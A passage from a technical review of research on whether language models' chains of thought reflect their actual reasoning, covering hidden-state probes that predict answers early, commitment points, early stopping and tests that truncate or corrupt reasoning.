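The contrast between recall and arithmetic could be due to something other than the task, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of probe. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, applied one method to 12 tasks. They used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason about these particular tasks. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes a single hidden state H and computes

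P = softmax(GeLU(HA)B·L),

where A compresses the state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, B expands the result to its original length, and L is the model's own output matrix. The result is a probability for each possible answer token. Only A and B are trained.

In the Parity task, the models determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence by counting through it in writing. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.51 for both models, which is no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. In another task, the models determine whether a path connects two points in a network. There, the answer became decodable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

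A jump in accuracy this close to the end may partly reflect the token the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes that signal from one for the final answer. This ambiguity does not affect the low accuracy before the jump.

On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the same method predicted the answer better than chance within the first few reasoning tokens. How early the answer can be read therefore depends on the task, even with the same model and probe. Kudo and colleagues point to a similar difference in work by Cox, where a probe could predict answers about sports before the chain began but struggled with logical deduction.

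Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a vague "gist", not the result of planned reasoning. As evidence, they report that on almost all the tasks, the early probe was less accurate than the model's direct answers, which were less accurate than its answers after a chain of thought. The comparison with direct answers doesn't settle the matter, because a small probe on a single hidden state could miss information that the whole network can use. Their other tests better support the idea that the models plan only a short way ahead. Early hidden states did not reliably predict how long the reasoning would be, except on tasks where its length followed the length of the question. Tokens further ahead were also generally harder to predict.

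Results vary by layer as well as by position. Xu and colleagues found answers easiest to decode between the middle of the network and its last layers. In DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues could decode them from layers 20 to 60. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to earlier layers without training a probe. The answer's probability was near chance in early layers and often rose sharply only near the end of the network. How early an answer can be read also depends on the method, because a trained probe can detect an answer in a form that the output step does not yet decode.

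### Predicting whether the model will be right

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict whether a model's chain of thought would end in a correct answer. The network's input was the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, working on mathematics problems from three collections. The test sets contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 60% to 76% of the time.

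Much of this is possible from the question alone. BERT, an older language model that the researchers trained on just the text, scored between 53.5% and 69.1%. The hidden states beat it by 7.3 percentage points on Olympiad problems with Llama, but by only 1.6 points on Chinese school problems with Mistral, which is about the sampling error for 1,000 test problems. The researchers also stopped every chain at 512 tokens, so some chains may have failed because they were cut off before they finished. A probe could predict those failures by recognising long problems.

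Success prediction is weak evidence that the model already has its answer. A student can often tell that an exam question is too hard without having solved it. In some cases, later reasoning did little to improve the prediction. For Llama on Olympiad problems, the prediction was 76.4% accurate before the chain and 75.9% accurate at its end. This could mean that the chain adds little to what the model has already worked out, or equally that difficulty is visible from the beginning. A related study, *Chain-of-Probe* (2025), tracked confidence instead. According to Scalena, Candussio and colleagues in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), that study showed that middle-layer signals can predict a model's confidence throughout its reasoning.

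Forecasting models offer a clearer case because researchers have both probed them and asked them for direct answers. Sarfati and colleagues studied models trained to predict world events from news articles in the prompt. They trained probes on the 8-billion-parameter version to predict whether a forecast would prove correct. They scored the probes by how often they ranked a randomly chosen correct forecast above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The probes scored about 0.76 at the end of the prompt and no higher late in the reasoning.

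They then made a 32-billion-parameter version answer with an empty reasoning section. This direct answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the direct answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended in the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

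Not all the mismatches are evidence that reasoning changed the answer. When the researchers repeatedly sampled the smaller model with its reasoning, 30% to 66% of its answers to a question matched its most common answer, depending on how much randomness they allowed. So two chains of reasoning for the same question can easily end in different forecasts.

Written reasoning also has less room to help in forecasting than in arithmetic, because it cannot supply a missing news report. The smaller model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when an article in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when none did.

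### When does the answer stop changing?

Commitment is the point after which further reasoning no longer changes the model's answer. Scalena and colleagues located it by forcing an answer after every sentence i and recording the model's confidence pᵢ. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest increase,

i* = the value of i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

The experiments covered GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence tended to jump at a single sentence instead of building gradually. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the jump, the model often had some confidence in one or more wrong answers, and reasoning chains where this happened were more than twice as long as those where it didn't.

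Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, while GPT-OSS-20B needed 43% to 68%. The researchers conclude that the boundary's position depends more on the model than on the task. This seems to conflict with the results on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, but the researchers had discarded every chain where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. That removed the easiest questions, where Boppana and colleagues found answers earliest, so the remaining tasks were bound to look more alike.

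If an answer settles halfway through a chain of reasoning, the model may have worked it out in writing in the first half. To test the two parts separately, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to 2025 AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the point where the answer settled, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after that point. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

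The researchers call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. But damaging that reasoning changed the answer in 28% of runs, which does not fit the description well. The comparison is also uneven, because the model still had the intact first part to draw on when the damage came after the boundary, but had only the damaged first part in the other runs.

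A model's largest jump in confidence may not coincide with its last change of answer. For arithmetic problems, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can give the correct answer at some point from whether the answer stays correct at every later point tested. A model might reach the right answer, abandon it and return to it later. Treating the first correct answer as the point of commitment would then place commitment much too early.

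### Stopping the reasoning early

Developers could save computing time by ending the chain of reasoning once a probe can tell that the answer is settled. Boppana and colleagues did this when their probe was confident enough, but their published figures for the savings vary. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. In the body of the paper, stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence saves 68% on MMLU, though an earlier version of the paper reported 80%. The body also reports a 50% saving on GPQA-Diamond, but at a lower threshold of 80% confidence.

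Boppana and colleagues give results for both tests at 95% confidence in a summary published through Goodfire, where most of them work. The table compares these results with those of Scalena and colleagues, who trained probes to recognise when the model's current answer was its final one. They stopped the chain after one or more consecutive signals from the probes, then had the model answer.

| Study and model | Test | Tokens saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
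|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| Boppana and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| Boppana and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |
| Scalena and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, one signal | MATH-500 | 39% | 89% |
| Scalena and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, five signals | MATH-500 | 26% | 98% |

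On MATH-500, the probe that Scalena and colleagues trained did better than cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length, so it was responding to something about each chain. The uniform cut lowered accuracy from 80% to as little as 57%. The probe worked less well on logic puzzles, where it saved only 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

Other methods decide at the outset whether to reason at all. Sarfati and colleagues measured the spread of a forecasting model's direct answers and had the model reason less on questions where the answer was already clear, which saved 30% to 47% of tokens without losing accuracy. Xu and colleagues let the model write five reasoning tokens, then measured how evenly their probe spread its probability over the possible answers. If the probability was concentrated on a few answers, they skipped the rest of the chain. With their stricter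 threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and none of the Parity problems. Across all tasks it skipped only 2.8%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

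## What does it show that a probe can read the answer?

In information-theoretic terms, it is almost trivial to say that hidden states "encode" the answer when a probe can predict it before the reasoning starts. If a question has one right answer, anyone with the question and enough time can work it out. In that sense the question already contains the answer, and so does any scrambled version from which the question can be recovered exactly.

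Hidden states preserve the information in the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer with randomly chosen starting weights, the probability that two different prompts produce the same hidden state at the last token is zero, even after training by gradient descent. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same state. Their algorithm for rebuilding a prompt from the hidden states at one layer recovered every token of 100 test prompts in GPT-2 Small.

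In the problem A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, the hidden states at the end of the question "contain" the answer, 6, even if the model has added nothing to the question. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion about grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Measured by mutual information, the usual measure, hidden states contain exactly as much about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. Processing the sentence cannot add information about its grammar, because I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for every function f, where X is the sentence and Y is its grammar.

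If the model always writes the most probable token, the question determines the whole chain of thought, so the argument also applies to the model's eventual answer, right or wrong. If the model samples its tokens, the question determines only how probable each answer is.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but only someone who can break the code can use it. Their definition starts from a set V of prediction rules that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is

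H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f\[x\](y) over all rules f in V,

where f\[x\](y) is the probability that rule f gives to the true value y when it sees x. The usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the rule sees nothing. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

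Suppose problems like the one with A, B and C vary so that A is equally likely to take any of ten values. A reader who sees nothing has log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of uncertainty about A. A reader who can do three additions can use all 3.32 bits from the question alone. A reader who can do only one addition has to wait until the model writes "B = 5", and a reader who can only copy has to wait for "A = 6". The mutual information between the text and A is 3.32 bits throughout.

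A linear probe can add numbers itself, because it computes weighted sums. If one hidden state held the four numbers in the question as separate quantities, a probe could form their total z and give each possible answer k the score 2kz − k², which is highest when k equals z. The probe would then output 6 even though the model had not added anything. It could not multiply two numbers this way, so a successful linear probe is better evidence that the model computed the answer when the answer is a product than when it is a sum.

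### Did the probe learn the task?

Larger probes can learn more of the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

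| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored barely better than the linear one on the real task but memorised much better, so its high score is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

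Pimentel and colleagues object that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, since a weaker one underestimates the information in the states. Under their definition, learning the task is the same as finding the information. But they accept that this definition makes probing uninformative about the model, and they suggest studying how easily information can be extracted. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate. This reply seems right for the dispute over written reasoning, because nobody doubts that the answer follows from the question and the disagreement is about how much of the work the model has done before it writes.

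A probe can memorise the wording of its training problems without learning to predict answers to new ones. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon trained probes of increasing size on hidden states from before the reasoning. As the probes grew to 6.3 million parameters, accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new problems stayed between 16% and 19%, where guessing gives 18%.

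Other shortcuts still work on new questions. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether a state copied from a chain of thought will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the chain do so more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

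### A first guess or a worked-out result?

A probe may detect an answer that the model has computed but that is only a first guess. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' direct answers with their answers after a full chain of thought. When the direct answer was wrong, the reasoning often ended in the same wrong answer, most often on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. When first guesses persist, a probe that detects them will often predict the final answer too.

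In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 78% right when it answers directly and 90% right after reasoning.

| Invented numbers | Right after reasoning | Wrong after reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess right | 760 | 20 | 780 |
| First guess wrong | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The first guess and the final answer agree on 760 + 80 = 840 questions. A probe that perfectly reads only the first guess would therefore predict the final answer with 84% accuracy, but it would be wrong on all 160 questions where the reasoning changed the answer.

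How often the direct and final answers agree depends on how much their errors overlap. With a direct accuracy of p and a final accuracy of q, both above one half, agreement can range from p + q − 1 to 1 − |p − q|, or from 68% to 88% here. If the correctness of the first answer had no bearing on the correctness of the second, agreement would be 72%.

Researchers can check for this by scoring the probe only on questions where the direct and final answers differ. Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues propose, is more general. It trains one probe on a baseline B and another on B together with the hidden state, and takes the difference in performance as an estimate of

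I_V(state → answer | B) = H_V(answer | B) − H_V(answer | B, state).

They used each word's identity as the baseline for its part of speech. If the baseline B is the model's direct answer, a state that held only that first guess would add nothing. In the invented example, if yes and no are equally common and the reasoning changes each equally often, the first guess alone provides about 0.37 of the 1 bit needed to know the final answer.

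In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso gave Qwen2.5-7B yes/no logical deduction questions. The model got 78.4% right when answering directly and 88.6% after a chain of thought. Their probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.778 at predicting the final answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. If yes and no were equally common, a probe that read only the direct answer could score anything from 0.67 to 0.90. So this score isn't evidence that the model had worked out more than a guess.

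However, a guess does not explain the result as easily for questions about anachronisms. Qwen2.5-7B got 75.2% right when answering directly and 87.0% after reasoning, so the two answers could have agreed on at most 88.2% of the questions. Yet the probe scored 1.000, so the hidden state before the chain of reasoning must have contained information that the direct answer did not reflect. It may have contained a graded signal that the model converted to yes or no at a poor cut-off. Or the model may have had the answer but chosen the wrong letter, because the options appeared in random order.

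### Features that go with the answer

A probe may also detect a feature that tends to accompany the answer. Cox and colleagues applied the model's own output step to their probe directions to see which words each direction favoured, and found general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than answer labels. They consider it reasonable to call such a concept the model's pre-committed answer if it is enough to settle the question. It plausibly is enough for one of their sports questions, whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" makes sense, because an impression that the footballer and the phrase fit together is nearly the answer, but in a logic puzzle, an impression that the conclusion looks valid may be only a guess.

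Probes that predict whether the model will be right can rely on how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states improve on simple signals such as the length of an answer and the model's confidence in its tokens. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little across different questions once the baseline included difficulty. They could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is equal, so they held some information about the particular attempt.

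### The word about to be written

Once the model starts writing, a probe for its final answer may pick up the next word instead, because the hidden state must already contain the information needed to produce that word. Han and colleagues separated the two by looking for moments when the model was about to name a candidate answer that it would later reject.

They used artificial reasoning problems called DecisionDepth, in which several candidates play the same role and one is right. From the responses that ended in the right answer, they took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided that it had not yet named the right one. They then trained two probes of the same type on the same hidden states, one to predict the next candidate mentioned (M) and the other to predict the final answer (F). The emission gap is the difference between the two probes' gains over guessing:

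Δ_emit = \[Acc(M) − E\[1/(K − 1)\]\] − \[Acc(F) − E\[1/K\]\],

where Acc is accuracy, K is the number of candidates in a problem, and E is the average over problems. The guessing rate is higher for M because the next candidate is always a wrong one, so a probe that learned only to exclude the right one would choose among K − 1.

| Model and task | Next mention (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) | Emission gap |
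|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) | .696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) | .575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | .705 (.211) | .166 (.173) | .511 |

The logical deduction result is weaker evidence because it includes positions after the model had named the right answer. Only 61 responses met the stricter condition.

On DecisionDepth, the final answer became readable to the probe only as the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first named the answer in its conclusion, the probe's accuracy was .182, about the guessing rate. Accuracy rose to .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before, then fell to .389 two tokens after. A high score at one position can therefore mean only that the answer is the next word.

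To check that the probe could have found an earlier signal, the researchers added a vector representing the right candidate to Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was .975 with the full vector, .317 with a tenth of it and .249 with a thirtieth, compared with .221 for the unaltered states. So any natural signal in the same form as the added vector was very weak, though the model could hold the answer in some other form.

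The order reversed in tests of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on 467 MMLU questions. These tests used an attention probe at positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat its own by 63. The final-answer probe was 40 points above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model went on to answer wrongly, this probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not solving the questions itself. The two gains are hard to compare in size, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing.

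We can't tell from these experiments why the order reversed, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to test two models on both tasks with one method, but on DecisionDepth the probes for the next mention did not train reliably with either model. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer at layer 19. Han and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they had stopped enforcing a training check that the probes had failed. If it holds up, the difference between the models cannot fully explain the reversal, since Qwen3.5-4B favoured the next mention on DecisionDepth.

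Other controls failed too. With a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a probe trained on shuffled labels should have scored about .33 but reached .426, because the model tended to discuss the options in order. Llama-3.1-8B went through options A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter it mentioned did not indicate a choice. A steering experiment changed none of 400 answers, even when it targeted the answer's position, so it could not show whether either signal affects the model's decision.

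The DecisionDepth results weaken claims that rest on a jump in accuracy just before the model writes its answer, but they weaken Boppana and colleagues' early results on MMLU much less.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe can fail even when the answer is present, because the hidden states identify the whole question, which determines the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. A linear probe's failure shows only that the information can't be decoded linearly.

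Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. He steered each model with a vector derived from worked examples, and separately tried to decode the right output from its unsteered hidden states using the model's own output step. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the output step could not decode the answer at any layer. A small nonlinear probe could decode it in five of these, but no decoder he tried could in the other five. A control task ruled out six apparent successes where probes had exploited how often each label occurred. The five undecoded cases show that steering can produce an answer that none of his decoders could find in the unsteered model. They do not prove that the answer was already encoded there, because the steering vector may have started a calculation that the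 unsteered model had not begun.

Sometimes a probe fails because its training failed. On DecisionDepth, one type of probe read Qwen3.5-4B's next mention with 97% accuracy, while most probes of another type, tested with the model's reasoning mode on, did not learn at all. Han and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure to train is not evidence about what the hidden states contain.

A probe's failure to find an answer is more informative if the same probe can find a planted signal. At the end of MMLU prompts, one probe predicted Qwen3.5-4B's final answer 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same probe recovered a signal planted at a tenth of full strength 88% of the time. It would therefore have detected an answer encoded like the planted signal, but the model may store the answer differently or spread it over several positions.

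A model can also fail to use information that a probe can read from its hidden states. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials where a model gave the wrong value for a variable.

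## What does it show that damaged reasoning lowers accuracy?

If a model answers worse after someone damages its chain of thought, that suggests the model was using the text. In experiments by He and colleagues, models lost most of their accuracy when the whole chain was erased. Most other experiments use smaller edits to find out which parts of a chain matter. Their results are harder to interpret, because an edit can lower accuracy by removing a result the model needs, by supplying a false one, or by producing text unlike anything the model would write. Editing a step that matters can also leave accuracy unchanged if the same information appears elsewhere in the chain.

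### What each kind of edit removes

Suppose a model solves A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 by writing "C = 3, B = 5, A = 6". The table shows how the common edits change this chain.

| Edit | Chain afterwards | What the model loses | What remains or is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | "C = 3" | Every later step | An earlier result, which may be enough to finish |
| Mistake, rest kept | "C = 4, B = 5, A = 6" | The true value of C | A false value and later steps that contradict it |
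| Mistake, rest rewritten | "C = 4, B = 6, A = 7" | The true value of C and all that follows from it | A consistent chain with a false answer |
| Filler | "... ... ..." | All the content | Extra positions for computation |
| Paraphrase | "C comes to 3, so B is 5 and A is 6" | The original wording | All the content |
| Deletion of one sentence | "C = 3, A = 6" | The value of B | The steps on either side, including the answer |
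| Resampling after "C = 3" | "C = 3, A = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6" | The original continuation | A new one that the model wrote itself |

After the edit, the experimenter either makes the model answer immediately or lets it continue writing. An immediate answer shows what the model can get from the edited text in one forward pass. If the model continues, it may write the missing step again, so the test also measures how well it can repair the damage.

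Studies also differ in whether they measure how often the edit changes the model's answer or how far accuracy falls. If the written reasoning corrects as many answers as it spoils, damaging it can change many answers without lowering accuracy.

### The original tests

Most of these edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, tested a 175-billion-parameter dialogue model on eight multiple-choice tests. They sampled 100 chains of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each, then asked the model for the single most likely answer.

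In the truncation test, they cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the forced answer matched the answer after the full chain. If m(t) is the share of matching answers when the model sees a fraction t of the chain, their summary score is the area over that curve,

AOC = ∫₀¹ (1 − m(t)) dt.

The score is 0 if the answer never changes, and higher if the model needs more of the chain to reach its answer. The score for inserted mistakes is calculated the same way, with t as the fraction of the chain before the mistake.

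| Test | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

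The chain changed the model's answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions but on fewer than 10% of the school science questions. The choice of measure matters for LogiQA, which has the second-highest truncation score even though the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. The chain must have influenced many answers there, but it turned nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

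The researchers inserted mistakes by having another model rewrite one sentence of the chain with an error, and the original model then wrote the rest. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the edited chain gave the second figure as 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

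The mistake scores are 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the truncation scores on all eight tests. False information may account for some of the difference, but so may chance, because the model sampled the rest of the chain afresh and could have reached a different answer without any mistake. Resampling from the same point with the original sentence in place would measure the effect of chance.

Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with rows of "..." up to the length of the longest chain for each question, and accuracy never rose above that of answering directly. On two tests it fell slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. So extra positions alone did not explain why CoT helped this model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." because other researchers had found that filler without repetition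 gives more reliable measurements. One ellipsis adds almost no room for computation, so this version tests only the effect of removing the content.

Paraphrasing the reasoning had little effect on accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the model hides useful information in its choice of words. The researchers reworded only the beginning of each chain and let the model write the rest, because the model almost always states its answer in the last few sentences, and a paraphrase of the whole chain would have preserved that answer.

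The results also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after a CoT more often than the one with 175 billion. Models below 13 billion gained little from a CoT. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models changed their answers less often, and models of a given size changed theirs less often on easier problems. This is probably because a model relies less on its CoT when it can already answer directly. If so, each score applies only to the model and task tested, and the 2023 scores are a poor guide to current models.

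### When the last line gives the answer away

Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so a test that corrupts the end of the chain may destroy the answer and not the reasoning behind it. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

Garcia, an independent researcher, gave models these solutions as the chain, split each one into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, for example by swapping plus and minus signs or raising numbers by one. Garcia left the rest of the chain unchanged, whereas Lanham and colleagues had let the model rewrite everything after the mistake. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters.

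| Chain | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.210 |
| Without the answer line | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.897 | 0.920 |

Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 0.760 when the chain had its answer line but by only 0.040 when it did not. The paper gives the sample size for the first figure as 100 problems in some places and 300 in others, but the gap is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

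The model scored 0.06 without any chain, so it needed the chain as a whole. But once the answer line was removed, damaging any single third of the chain lowered accuracy by at most 0.063. The model could apparently work out the answer from the two thirds that remained intact.

On 60 artificial problems whose solutions never restate the answer, the pattern reversed. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 0.800 with intact chains, 0.700 with the last third corrupted and 0.033 with the first third corrupted. The first third of these chains doesn't contain the answer, but it assigns the problem's quantities to variables that the later steps use. The result therefore looks more like a real dependence on earlier steps, though Garcia takes it as further evidence that corruption tests find where the answer appears in the text.

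In another experiment, Garcia combined correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong answer line. With a correct line, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.00 after correct steps and 0.95 after corrupted ones. With a wrong line, it scored 0.40 after correct steps and 0.02 after corrupted ones. So the steps hardly mattered when the line gave the right answer, but they mattered a good deal when the model had to ignore a wrong line to answer correctly.

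With the same type of chain, larger Qwen2.5 models were less likely to follow a wrong line that came after correct steps. They followed it in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The largest model got 94% of these problems right, compared with 30% when it saw only the question, so it must have been using the steps. The decline with size is less regular across model families. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line in 30% of cases, and Qwen3-14B in 48%.

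The effect depends on where the wrong answer appears. When Garcia moved it from the end of the chain to a heading above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it in only 2% of cases. The effect does not depend on who wrote the chain, because Qwen2.5-3B followed wrong answers about as often after its own reasoning (69%) as after GSM8K's solutions (63%). Instruction tuning can't be the main cause either, since a version of Qwen2.5-7B without it followed the wrong answer in 90% of cases.

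The steps can still matter while the model is writing them. Garcia also had Qwen2.5-3B write its own chains and forced an answer after each step. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after it, 14% after the second and 27% after the third, compared with 56% for the complete chain, so the model needed to write most of the chain to reach its answer. Once a finished chain states the answer, however, the model can copy it, and damage to the earlier steps no longer matters much. Corrupting a finished chain therefore tests how a model reads reasoning, which can differ from how it used the same reasoning while writing.

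Truncation is less open to this objection. When Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short on AQuA and made the model answer, its answer seldom matched its final one until the text reached the last two sentences, where the model usually states its answer. This shows that the model usually could not produce its final answer from the earlier text, but not that the last two sentences contributed most of the reasoning.

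### A three-part check

Garcia proposes three requirements for any study that corrupts reasoning:

- Researchers should first test the model on the question alone. If it does about as well without the chain, its accuracy after an edit reveals nothing about which steps matter.
- They should find out where the chains state the answer. If they always do so in the same place, the researchers should repeat the experiment without that statement.
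- They should corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately and report all three results. A large loss at the end means little unless the losses elsewhere are known.

The second requirement is hard to meet because removing a line can introduce new errors. In one version of the experiment, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." This led Phi-3-mini to put a minus sign in front of 58 of 100 answers, and Qwen2.5-7B in front of 94 of 100. A more neutral sentence removed most of these errors, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with intact steps was still only 0.273, compared with 0.606 with the answer line. With the neutral sentence, corrupting the last third of the steps raised its accuracy by 0.117.

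Garcia therefore looked separately at the 76 problems that this model solved both with and without the answer line. On those, corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.974 with the line and by 0.105 without it. The comparison supports the main finding, but it covers only a quarter of the problems, and these may be the problems whose answers are easiest to recover from the earlier steps.

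Garcia also presents the GSM8K experiment as a repeat of Lanham and colleagues' protocol, but the methods differ, which limits what we can conclude from it about their results. In their mistake test, the model wrote its own answer line after the mistake, so there was no supplied correct answer line to offset the false steps.

### Text written after the answer has settled

Some studies use hidden states to choose which steps to edit. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer at each reasoning step. It counted the model as committed when that probability exceeded 0.3, and compared this with whether the correct answer had yet appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven tests, the two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

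Agreement varied much more between tests than between models. Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.4% on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 4.4% on ProsQA, which requires finding a route through a network of facts. The measure is also rather crude, because the written answer counts as having arrived as soon as the right words appear, even if the model is only listing them as one possibility.

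In the most common kind of mismatch, 58.0% of the total, the probability of the answer hardly changed during the step. The researchers call these steps "confabulated" and interpret them as text the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. To test whether such a step affected the answer, they replaced it with text of the same length from a flagged step in another problem, kept the rest of the chain, and had the model answer.

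| Step replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flagged step | −0.002 |
| A step one or two places away | −0.020 |
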